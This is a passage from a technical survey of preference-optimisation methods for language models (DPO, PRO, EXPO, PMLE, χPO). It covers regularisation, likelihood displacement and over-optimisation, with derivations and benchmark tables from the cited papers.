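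Asadi and colleagues suggest that a penalty on unseen responses may not be needed, because DPO's loss provides little incentive to move probability among texts very different from those in the dataset. In their experiments, a larger $\beta$ reduced the reverse KL over the whole distribution, estimated from 32 policy samples per test prompt. This KL is an average, so it can be small even while a rare but harmful kind of answer becomes more common. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that no one clearly understands which unseen responses gain probability.

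The answer to that question determines whether displacement does damage, as it did when Razin and colleagues' refusal training moved probability to compliant answers. Holding the combined probability of two refusals near its reference value would counter part of that shift, and might also keep similarly worded refusals from losing probability. Neither *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* nor Pipano and colleagues tested refusals, so it is unknown whether the protection extends that far.

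## Separating the preference signal from the regulariser: PRO, EXPO and PMLE

C2-DPO and N-DPO add a constraint to the DPO loss. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), Explicit Preference Optimization (EXPO) and preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE), all from 2025, instead write the loss as two separate terms. One term depends on the annotators' preferences, and the other, the regulariser, keeps the policy close to the reference model. Separating them is useful because the regulariser needs no labels, so it can use responses that no annotator has seen.

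### The regulariser inside DPO

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that the DPO loss already contains a regulariser. Let $r_\theta(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, let $z=r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)$, and let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The DPO loss for this pair is $-p\log\sigma(z)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$. Since $\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)=z$, the same loss equals

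$$\underbrace{-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,z}_{\text{preference term}}\;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(z)+\log\sigma(-z)\big]}_{\text{regulariser}}.$$

The regulariser does not depend on $p$. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(z)$, so it is lowest at $z=0$, where the policy gives the two responses the same odds as the reference model. If all annotators prefer $y_1$, the preference term pushes $z$ up with a constant force of ½. The regulariser pushes back with a force of $\sigma(z)-\frac12$, which approaches ½ as $z$ grows but never reaches it. The net force is $\sigma(-z)$, the weight in DPO's gradient.

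Averaging over all pairs of responses from some distribution $\mu$ gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(z))\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tfrac12,$$

where $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is a coin with probability $q$ of heads. The score $s(y)$ measures how far above or below one half a response's average chance of winning a comparison lies. Each response now has its own score, so the loss can also use a verdict on a single response, coded as $+\frac12$ or $-\frac12$, or a numerical rating with the average subtracted.

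### Why one pair leaves the level open

DPO estimates both the preference term and the regulariser from the two labelled responses. The responses' scores are equal and opposite, so adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves the preference term unchanged. It also leaves $z$, and therefore the regulariser, unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this *likelihood underdetermination*, because the loss determines the difference between the two log-probabilities but not their individual values.

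The regulariser, when computed over all possible pairs, is zero only if the policy equals the reference model. Training with this full regulariser gives every unlabelled response $C$ times its reference probability, with the same $C$ for all of them. The multiple is higher than $C$ for responses with a positive score and lower for those with a negative score. Guo and colleagues conclude that underdetermination comes from computing the regulariser on the labelled pair alone.

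The full sum runs over every possible text, and generating extra samples to estimate it is, by their account, typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. PRO instead groups all unlabelled responses into one item, the *hyper response* $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is one minus that of the labelled responses, so computing it requires no generation. For a pair, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\tfrac12\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r_y-r_{\mathcal{H}})+\log\sigma(r_{\mathcal{H}}-r_y)\big],$$

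where $r_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the implied reward of the hyper response. This is the DPO loss plus two artificial ties, as if annotators had split evenly between each labelled response and everything else.

In the four-output example, $\mathcal{H}$ consists of A and B and has a reference probability of 0.4. If all annotators prefer W and $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.42 for W, 0.19 for L and 0.39 for A and B together. DPO has no finite optimum for the same label.

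For a single response with score $s=\pm\frac12$, the loss is

$$-\beta\,s\log\pi_\theta(y)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\big[\log\sigma(r_y-r_{\mathcal{H}})+\log\sigma(r_{\mathcal{H}}-r_y)\big].$$

The formulas in the paper's appendix omit a minus sign in the paired case and multiply the $\alpha$ term by $\beta$ in this one, so the versions here follow the paper's general loss. The push on a rejected response is a constant $\beta/2$, and the regulariser's pull is at most $\alpha\beta/2$. A finite optimum therefore requires $\alpha > 1$, a threshold similar to PMPO's. The paired loss has a finite optimum without tuning $\alpha$.

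### What the experiments leave out

When responses are long, $\mathcal{H}$ has almost all the probability before and after training, so $r_{\mathcal{H}}$ is practically zero. Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero in every reported experiment. The method they tested is therefore DPO plus a penalty on each labelled response for moving away from its reference probability.

This penalty still fixes the level of the log-probabilities. At the log-probability changes that Mouiche and Bahi measured under DPO ($-11.90$ and $-26.35$, with $\beta=0.1$), PRO would push both responses up, the preferred one with a force of 0.046 and the dispreferred one with a force of 0.024. PRO pulls each response back separately, whereas C2-DPO penalises only a combination of the two.

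PRO protects unlabelled responses less than the theory suggests. Guo and colleagues argue that fixing the total probability of $\mathcal{H}$ stops the probability of any unlabelled response from rising indefinitely. But if that total is almost one, the probability of a single bad response could rise from almost zero to almost one without changing the total. Like C2-DPO, PRO can protect unlabelled responses only through the parameters they share with labelled ones.

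### PRO on three kinds of feedback

The first tests used Pythia-6.9B and Anthropic's dialogue data. DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate declined. The average length of KTO's answers rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate dropped by 6.6%. Growing length is a common sign that a model is exploiting its training signal. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation, and the probability of preferred responses rose.

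The next table shows each method's best result over a range of $\beta$ for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-controlled win rate. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format. ARC consists of school-level science questions, and GPQA of graduate-level ones. "PRO, single" treats the two responses in a pair as separate verdicts.

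| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 | 42.2 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 | 33.0 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 | 42.4 | 32.1 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 | 43.8 | 32.6 |
| PRO, single | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

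PRO's main gain over DPO is around ten points on IFEval. Its lead over the best competing method is small on most tests, but no competitor does well on all of them. Splitting the pairs into single verdicts barely reduced PRO's performance, which supports the claim that one loss can handle both kinds of feedback.

Guo and colleagues compared PRO with NCA on numerical ratings, using all four rated responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PRO scored 49.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 45.8 for NCA. Their scores on ARC, IFEval and GPQA were within a point of each other. PRO's TruthfulQA score fell to 45.9 with two responses per prompt instead of four, so the additional, mostly worse responses were useful.

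The hardest test removed 99% of either the desired or the undesired responses from the dialogue data. The table gives PRO's win rates at different values of $\alpha$. With the full data, the win rate was 53.4%.

| Remaining data | α = 2.5 | α = 10 | α = 17.5 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of desired responses | 5.6% | 35.2% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| 1% of undesired responses | 48.9% | 50.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

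With few desired responses, both PRO at its default $\alpha$ and KTO produced repetitive, meaningless text, and KTO's win rate was 22.6%. Raising $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold did not help, but raising $\alpha$ did. The formula partly explains this. At the $\beta=0.003$ used here, the optimum for a single response shifts its log-probability by about 280 when $\alpha=2.5$ and by 38 when $\alpha=17.5$. A shift of 280 is larger than the total log-probability of many responses, so the default $\alpha$ hardly restrains the policy.

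By the same calculation, a tenfold increase in $\beta$ should have worked about as well. Guo and colleagues explain that it didn't because $\beta$ determines how quickly the regulariser's pull reaches its maximum, but only $\alpha$ raises that maximum. With about a hundred undesired responses for every desired one, pushing down the other responses probably makes the few desired ones less likely too, and a pull with a low maximum can't compensate. The recovery is impressive, but it depended on a search over $\alpha$, and the best value was far from the default.

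### EXPO: fitting the policy's own odds

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) drops the DPO loss and uses the preferred response's share of the pair's total probability, which Maximum Preference Optimization calls $q_\theta$: $p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$.

Their *compositional* loss fits this share to the annotators' choices and adds a forward-KL anchor with weight $\lambda$:

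$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

EXPO's supervised term is the one Maximum Preference Optimization uses early in training, but EXPO anchors the policy to samples from the reference model instead of that model's fine-tuning data. The samples need no labels and can be generated from prompts outside the preference data.

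In the four-output example, the compositional loss keeps the combined probability of W and L at 0.6 for every $\lambda$, and A and B at their reference values. The anchor alone determines these quantities, because the supervised term depends only on how W and L divide their total. W's share of that total is $(1+0.2\lambda)/(1+0.6\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$ the optimal probabilities of W, L, A and B are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, the same as for the three-part objective with $a=b=0.5$ and $\beta=2$. Unlike that objective, which had no optimum when its anchor was too weak, EXPO has one for any positive $\lambda$, because its push on L weakens as L becomes less likely.

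The *regression* loss uses no samples from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\big(p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)-\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)-(1-\lambda)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference model. Averaged over annotators, its target is $\lambda p_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\lambda)p^*$, with $p^*$ the share who prefer the response. This target is finite even when annotators agree, but the loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. With one pair per prompt, it leaves the absolute level as open as DPO does.

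### Two properties that DPO lacks

Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy $\pi^*$ as the one whose odds match the annotators' choices. If 75% of annotators prefer one response to another, $\pi^*$ produces it three times as often. They then prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, cannot have two properties:

- *Preservation*: the loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is wrong and leaves it alone where the reference model is already ideal.
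- *Interpolation*: as the regularisation weight goes from its lowest to its highest value, the optimum moves from $\pi^*$ to the reference model.

Two prompts with two possible responses each are enough to test the claim about preservation. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the first response to each prompt. The reference model already gives that response a probability of 75% on one prompt and 50% on the other. The table shows the first response's probability at the optimum of each loss.

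| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 75% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 90% | 75% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 84% | 63% |
| EXPO compositional, λ = 0.1 | 75% | 73% |
| EXPO regression, λ = 0.2 | 75% | 70% |

DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by $3^{1/\beta}$ on both prompts, because the annotators' choices are the same on both. At $\beta=1$ this exactly corrects the odds on the prompt where the reference model is wrong, but overshoots on the prompt where it is already right. Every finite $\beta$ changes the odds on both. EXPO does not change the odds on the prompt where the reference model is right, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because those odds already optimise both of its terms. The mathematical claim is therefore correct.

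DPO shares its optimum with RLHF, so the objection applies equally to RLHF, which adjusts the reference model's odds instead of replacing them. Whether 90% is worse than 75% depends on why annotators disagree. Matching their proportions preserves useful variety if their tastes differ, but if some of them make mistakes, it trains the policy to give the worse answer a quarter of the time.

The proof also assumes that the data reflect the true proportions. Public datasets usually have one label per pair, so the observed preference for the chosen response is 100%. If the single label on the right prompt favours the first response, EXPO at $\lambda=0.1$ raises its probability from 75% to 98%. Hu and colleagues raise this problem for DPO, whose optimum then ignores the reference model. For EXPO, preservation would depend on the network averaging labels across similar prompts, which the theorem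 does not cover.

### What EXPO achieved in practice

A synthetic experiment confirmed the interpolation result. With three responses and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO reached these values at $\lambda=10^{-5}$, whereas DPO and IPO put all their probability on the first response. A weight this small is unusual, but DPO's default of $\beta=0.1$ would also give the first response a probability of 0.999 at the optimum. At $\beta=1$, the DPO optimum would be 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, quite close to the ideal.

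Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on film reviews. Both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, as judged by GPT-4o. On the dialogue data, EXPO's answers were slightly more varied than DPO's. Distinct word pairs made up 35% of the total for the compositional loss, 33% for the regression loss and 29% for DPO.

On a larger model, Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, they tested only the regression loss. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. EXPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 14.6%, so EXPO's advantage is that it matched DPO with shorter answers. The compositional loss, which fixes absolute probabilities, has no published result at this size.

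### PMLE: alignment as learning a distribution

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) also starts from a target policy $\pi^*$ and treats comparisons as evidence about it. The paper objects that RLHF has no good setting for its KL penalty as data accumulate. A fixed penalty keeps the policy near the reference model forever, and a penalty that shrinks to zero makes the policy put all its probability on one response. The proposed alternative assumes that the odds of annotators preferring $a$ to $b$ are a power of the target policy's own odds,

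$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(a\succ b)}{\mathbb{P}(b\succ a)}=\Big(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\Big)^{\gamma},$$

and looks for the policy that makes the observed choices most likely. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At $\gamma=1$, PMLE's preference term is EXPO's supervised term. Up to scaling, the whole objective is the basic objective from *Soft Preference Optimization*, with $\gamma$ in place of $\alpha$. PMLE adds a statistical guarantee.

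The theorem concerns the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises the loss on $n$ comparisons with $\beta=0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Doubling the data halves the bound, whereas applying earlier analyses directly would give an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Besides the model of annotators' choices, the theorem needs three assumptions. The target policy must belong to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. Every candidate's log-probabilities must stay within a distance $R$ of their average for the prompt. The responses in the dataset must cover what the target policy would produce. The constant $C_\Pi$ measures this coverage by limiting how much larger a candidate's error can be on the target policy's responses than on those in the dataset.

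The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a factor that, according to the proof, grows roughly like $e^{8R}$. If log-probabilities vary by only 10 in either direction, this factor is about $10^{35}$, so the theorem establishes the rate of learning but gives no useful number for a real language model. *Beyond RLHF* lists a better dependence on $R$ as future work. The limit on $R$ also assumes away a collapse onto one response, since a collapsed policy has unbounded log-probabilities. The practical method includes a KL penalty, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

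The target policy depends heavily on $\gamma$. If 75% of annotators prefer $a$, the target policy's odds of choosing $a$ are $3^{1/\gamma}$ to 1. At $\gamma=1$ the odds are 3 to 1, as in EXPO. The summarisation experiments used $\gamma=0.01$, which makes them $3^{100}$ to 1. With this setting, even a moderate preference between two responses produces a target nearly as one-sided as the collapsed policy the method is supposed to avoid.

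### PMLE against DPO and RLHF

The summarisation tests used Reddit posts and two Pythia models. The table gives the reverse KL to the reference model and the win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 on 600 posts and averaged over three training runs. Preference distillation, another method from *Beyond RLHF*, first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's predicted preferences.

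| Method | 2.8B: win rate | KL | 6.9B: win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 64.4 | 55.6% | 54.5 |
| PMLE | 49.1% | 31.4 | 59.0% | 24.2 |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 24.9 | 82.0% | 24.4 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 28.4 | 83.9% | 29.1 |

PMLE did somewhat better than DPO at less than half the KL. *Beyond RLHF* credits the lower KL to the penalty on fresh samples, but that penalty was weak, with a weight of 0.00001, or 0.001 after rescaling the loss to match *Soft Preference Optimization*. PMLE also trained with batches eight times as large as DPO's and a third of the learning rate, so it made far fewer and smaller updates in one epoch. This alone could account for much of the difference in KL.

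The gap between PMLE and the methods that use a reward model is much larger, at over 20 points. Those methods also trained on newly generated responses and took about 2.5 days on four A100 processors, compared with six hours for PMLE and three for DPO. Separating the regulariser from the preference signal did not close the gap between training on stored comparisons and training on newly generated, scored responses.

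On Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with UltraFeedback, PMLE had a length-controlled win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO had 44.7%. PMLE scored 46.5 on Arena-Hard and 8.30 on MT-Bench, and DPO scored 45.1 and 8.32. It is hard to say how much better PMLE is in general, because it leads by over eight points on one benchmark but is close to DPO on the other two.

### Requirements compared with DPO

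| Method | Generation | Use of the reference model | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | log-probabilities of the pair | β |
| PRO | none | log-probabilities of the labelled responses | β, and α for single verdicts and ratings |
| EXPO, regression | none | log-probabilities of the pair | λ |
| EXPO, compositional | once, before training | source of the stored samples | λ |
| PMLE | throughout training | scores every new sample | β and γ |

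PRO and the regression form of EXPO need about the same training resources as DPO, and can also use stored reference log-probabilities. Compositional EXPO does not need the reference model during training either, but it requires a set of generated responses, each of which adds a forward and a backward pass. PMLE generates text during training and scores it with both models, which doubled the training time in the summarisation experiment. It also keeps the reference model in memory, unless the trained weights are an adapter that can be switched off.

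These methods need more tuning than their number of settings suggests. PRO's best $\alpha$ rose sevenfold when the data became unbalanced, and PMLE's $\gamma$ changes the target policy itself. Hu and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 made little difference to EXPO's regression loss on dialogue data, which suggests that EXPO is the easiest of the three to tune. None of the three papers compares its method with either of the others, and DPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 ranges from 16.7% to 44.7% across the papers because the starting models differ.

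## Over-optimisation and dependence on the reference model

The main reason to keep a policy close to the reference model is to limit over-optimisation, where training past some point continues to improve the objective but makes the responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for RLHF. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold score. The coefficients of the gold-score curves changed smoothly with the size of the second model.

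DPO trains no separate reward model, but DPO policies deteriorate in much the same way.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy can learn to produce unfamiliar text that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, the implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the same network defines both the reward and the policy. If training raises the implicit reward of a bad response outside the dataset, the same update makes the policy more likely to produce that response.

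Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, put the log-ratios of all possible responses into one vector. Each comparison is then a row with $+1$ for the preferred response, $-1$ for the dispreferred one and zeros elsewhere, and the loss depends only on the products of these rows with the vector. A finite dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so many different policies reach the same loss.

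Their smallest example has three responses, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore has the same loss as one with 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%, although no annotator has seen the third response. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to some paths outside the dataset and made the two paths in the dataset less likely.

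Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting because the policy can produce responses for which the dataset contains no judgements. They ask whether the problem arises because the data contain too little information or because existing algorithms use it badly, and argue that the algorithms are at least part of the cause.

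### The 2024 curves and later evidence

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, saved four intermediate checkpoints during the single epoch of training, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grows, the win rate first rises and then falls.

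When the constraint was weak, the models performed best after a quarter of the epoch. The 1B model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and over-optimised almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Additional runs with Gemma-2-2B and with Anthropic's dialogue data showed similar trends.

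They also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. If $R$ measures the gain over the starting model, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data support the hump more than this particular formula.

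For models of a given size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so neither helped to locate the peak. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The log-probability of preferred responses also fell while quality was still improving, so some displacement occurred during useful training. A likelihood term or forward-KL anchor strong enough to prevent any fall might therefore also prevent some of the improvement.

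Later experiments confirm DPO's decline. Huang and colleagues repeated the summarisation task with Pythia-1B, averaging over three random seeds, and compared DPO with χPO, their own method. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
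| | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In a two-epoch run, DPO's performance peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then declined. Pipano and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs. Their run extends the evidence to 8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, and most of the evidence comes from the same summarisation data.

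### How unanimous labels lead to degenerate policies

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) describe exactly which policies minimise the DPO loss in a simple case. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the model has a separate parameter for every response. Because each pair has only one label, the Bradley-Terry model fits it best when the reward difference is infinite. The loss therefore approaches its minimum only as the probability of every dispreferred response goes to zero.

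A policy can minimise the loss even if it gives preferred responses a probability barely above zero and puts the rest on text outside the dataset. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not whether the policy minimises the loss.

The assumptions are more realistic than they look, because public datasets usually have one label per pair and the models have billions of parameters. But the result only identifies where the loss is lowest and doesn't describe the path training takes. If every response had a separate parameter, gradient descent from the reference model would raise the score of each preferred response. Those scores can fall only when responses share parameters, a case Fisch and colleagues study in a second model.

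That model is a bag of words, which gives each token one fixed probability regardless of context. Suppose it has five equally likely tokens, the preferred response is *a b c d* and the dispreferred one is *a b c e*. DPO raises the score of *d* and lowers that of *e*. The probability of the preferred response first rises from 0.0016 to about 0.0022, then falls to 0.0006 by the time the two scores have moved by 2 each. At that point the string *d d d d* has a probability of 0.24. The example exaggerates the effect, because real language models take context into account, but it illustrates how training on a small difference between two responses can favour text that resembles neither.

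Their remedy is to fit a reward model first and then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_{\mathrm{model}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{implicit}})^2\big].$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{implicit}}$ is the difference between their implicit rewards under the policy. The reward model's scores are finite, so the target is finite. The pairs need no labels, and one can compute all the scores before training. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises this loss is also optimal for RLHF if the data cover every possible response. No real dataset does, and with one pair per prompt the loss still determines only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

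The researchers tested distillation on summarisation data in which they controlled how often the longer summary won. An "oracle" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. When shorter summaries won more often, although the oracle generally favoured longer ones, distillation earned clearly more reward than DPO and IPO. The best version in this setting used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, so its designers already knew which bias they wanted to correct. Without an artificial bias, the gain was small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%.

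### Why KL regularisation may be too weak

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is a poor measure of how far to trust a reward estimate. Suppose a reward model is wrong by one point on some rare kind of response and right on everything else, and a policy puts half of its probability on that kind. The average error on the policy's responses is then 0.5, however rare the kind was in the data. Three divergences penalise this policy very differently:

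| Reference probability of the rare kind | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.69 | 8.5 | 12,500,000 |

The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

The advantage of the $\chi^2$-divergence, $D_{\chi^2}$, is that it relates directly to the reward error. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error on the reference model's responses, the average error on the policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{(1+D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon^2}$. Penalising $D_{\chi^2}$ therefore discounts a reward in proportion to its uncertainty, an approach that reinforcement-learning researchers call pessimism.

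χPO adds this divergence to the KL penalty, which changes one function in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(t_w)-\beta\phi(t_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(t)=t+\log t,\qquad t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The algorithm also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to a fixed range. DPO is the case $\phi(t)=\log t$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as it is under the reference model. With the chi-squared term, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

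Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, two of them so rare that a dataset of $n$ pairs may contain neither. For $n=100$ that happens about 13% of the time. The data then cannot distinguish the good rare response from the bad one, and the reward estimate may confuse them. At $\beta=0.1$ the formulas give these probabilities:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
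|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0% | 4% |

The true average reward is 0.26 under the reference model, 0.20 under DPO and 0.47 under χPO. A larger $\beta$ would improve DPO considerably, raising its reward to about 0.42 at $\beta=0.2$. But Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate construction that no choice of $\beta$ fixes DPO's problem in general.

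Their main theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. If $J$ is the average true reward and $\beta$ is chosen to suit $\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

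The coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ measures how well the reference model's responses cover those of $\pi^*$. χPO needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, whereas guarantees for DPO need it for every policy in the class $\Pi$. The theorem assumes that:

- annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$;
- both responses in each pair come from the reference model;
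- the class $\Pi$ contains the optimum of the regularised problem;
- implicit reward differences stay below $V_{\max}$.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is essential. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a comparable guarantee when preferences may be cyclic. The coverage condition is also demanding for language models. A policy that doubles the probability of the better half of the reference model's responses has a coefficient of 2. If a policy always gives one response, to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a billion, its coefficient is a billion.

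In the Pythia-1B experiment, χPO held up far better than DPO under long training and weak regularisation, but it also declined after four epochs at $\beta=0.05$. χPO limits how far probabilities can rise but not how far they can fall. When a response has become much less probable, $t$ is close to zero and $\phi(t)$ is nearly the logarithm that DPO uses.

### A supervised loss as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach pessimism through an imaginary adversary. It picks a reward model that fits the annotators' choices well but makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with some baseline distribution $\mu$ of responses. For a given reward $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the RLHF optimum. Its advantage over the baseline is

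$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r]=\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a supervised loss on the baseline responses, up to a constant. The adversary minimises it together with the label-fitting loss, which becomes the DPO loss once the reward is written in terms of the policy. The result, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on the baseline $\mu$. The supervised term is the maximum-likelihood term that Pang and colleagues and Meta added to DPO if the baseline consists of the preferred responses, and a forward-KL anchor if the baseline is the reference model.

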